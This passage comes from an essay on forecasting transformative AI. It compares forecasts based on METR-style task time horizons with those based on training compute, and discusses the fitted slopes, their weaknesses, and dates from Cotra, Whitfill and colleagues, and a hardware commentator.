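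The months and years in the table also count continuous hours, so they represent more working time than they seem to. A reader pointed out that a 24-hour task takes a person three working days. By the same logic, 2.5 months is about 1,800 hours, or most of a working year. Another reader noted that AI that could complete half of all projects that size might speed up AI research considerably, so 1e31 FLOP may be closer to what transformative AI requires than the 100-year figure is.

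The fitted line is weak evidence for any of these numbers. Compute explained about 73% of the variation, and release date explained more. The author could not separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, because newer models had more compute and better algorithms. Qwen2 72B, for example, used roughly as much compute as the older GPT-3.5 but could do much longer tasks. Epoch AI had no compute estimates for several important reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3. When he used only GPT models, the fit was much better but rested on four points, and the slope fell to 0.509. With that slope, going from 2.5-month tasks to 100-year tasks takes 5.3 orders of magnitude more compute instead of 3.9.

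One reader also noted that the data included mostly frontier models. A wider sample, with models of many sizes that developers had trained equally well, might show a closer link with compute. Whitfill and colleagues later compared models this way within two model families and found a fairly steady relationship. Another reader expected the slope to change once developers spent as much chip time on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. A trend fitted to models from before 2025 would then be a poor guide to later ones.

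### What dates do forecasters give now?

Forecasts based on time horizons tend to fall at the early end of the usual range, which runs from the late 2020s to the 2040s. One reader, replying to the attempt to link task length to compute, asked o3 to guess the effective training compute of each OpenAI model, a method he admitted "doesn't really make sense". He estimated that one-month tasks would need about 3.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than o3, which AI would reach in early 2029 if effective compute grows 10x a year. Whitfill and colleagues also forecast that AI will reach one-month tasks in 2029, unless growth in compute slows.

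The hardware commentator still forecasts in terms of compute. In mid-2025, he gave AGI a 10% chance by the end of 2027, about 30% by 2030 and about 80% by 2045, with a median around 2034. He left the remaining 20% for later dates, partly because he thought governments might agree to pause AI development. He tied each probability to an increase in compute. He put 10% on the next tenfold increase being enough, 20% on the one after that, and 50% on a further 1,000-fold increase after 2030.

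If we start from 4e26 FLOP and spread the probability evenly within each stage, his percentages imply a median requirement of about 6e29 FLOP, with quartiles at about 2e28 and 2e31. This is close to the log-uniform distribution from 1e27 to 1e33. But his figures refer to physical compute, used with whatever algorithms developers have when they reach each level. He also based them on his impression of how capable current models are and how much scaling has helped so far, not on a separate estimate of what AGI requires.

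His 50% interval for dates runs from about 2029 to the early 2040s, roughly 13 years. Cotra's 2020 probabilities imply an interval of about 56 years, from 2039 to 2095, so his forecast is earlier and much narrower. His compute quartiles are three orders of magnitude apart and hers were seven, which explains much of the difference. He also expects developers to cover the first two orders of magnitude by about 2030, before growth slows sharply.

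The spread between forecasters' dates has not narrowed as clearly, because they are predicting different milestones. An AI system could complete half of a set of one-month software tasks without making the world economy grow ten times faster. A forecaster who expects the first milestone in 2029 and one who expects the second in 2045 may therefore agree with each other. Some of the apparent movement towards earlier dates since 2020 comes from forecasters choosing milestones that are easier to reach.

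### What forecasters lose without a compute axis

Compute gives forecasters advance notice that the newer measures don't. Epoch AI can see a data centre under construction a year or two before anyone trains a model in it, but METR can only measure a time horizon once the model exists. Forecasters also know roughly what would slow the growth of compute, such as shortages of power, chips or money. A trend in task length over calendar time combines the effects of compute, algorithms, data and engineering. Release date predicts task length well because these have all grown together, but that also means the trend can't show what would happen if only one slowed.

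A forecaster who stops using compute also loses the loose limits that biology provides. Evolution's total of 1e41 FLOP, if that would be enough, sets an upper limit on the compute required. The time horizon has no comparable upper limit, so the forecaster has to decide whether the ability to do tasks of one month, one year or 100 years would be transformative. In the attempt to link task length to compute, lengthening the task from 2.5 months to 100 years raised the requirement from 1e31 to 1e35 FLOP. That increase of four orders of magnitude is more than half the distance between Cotra's quartiles.
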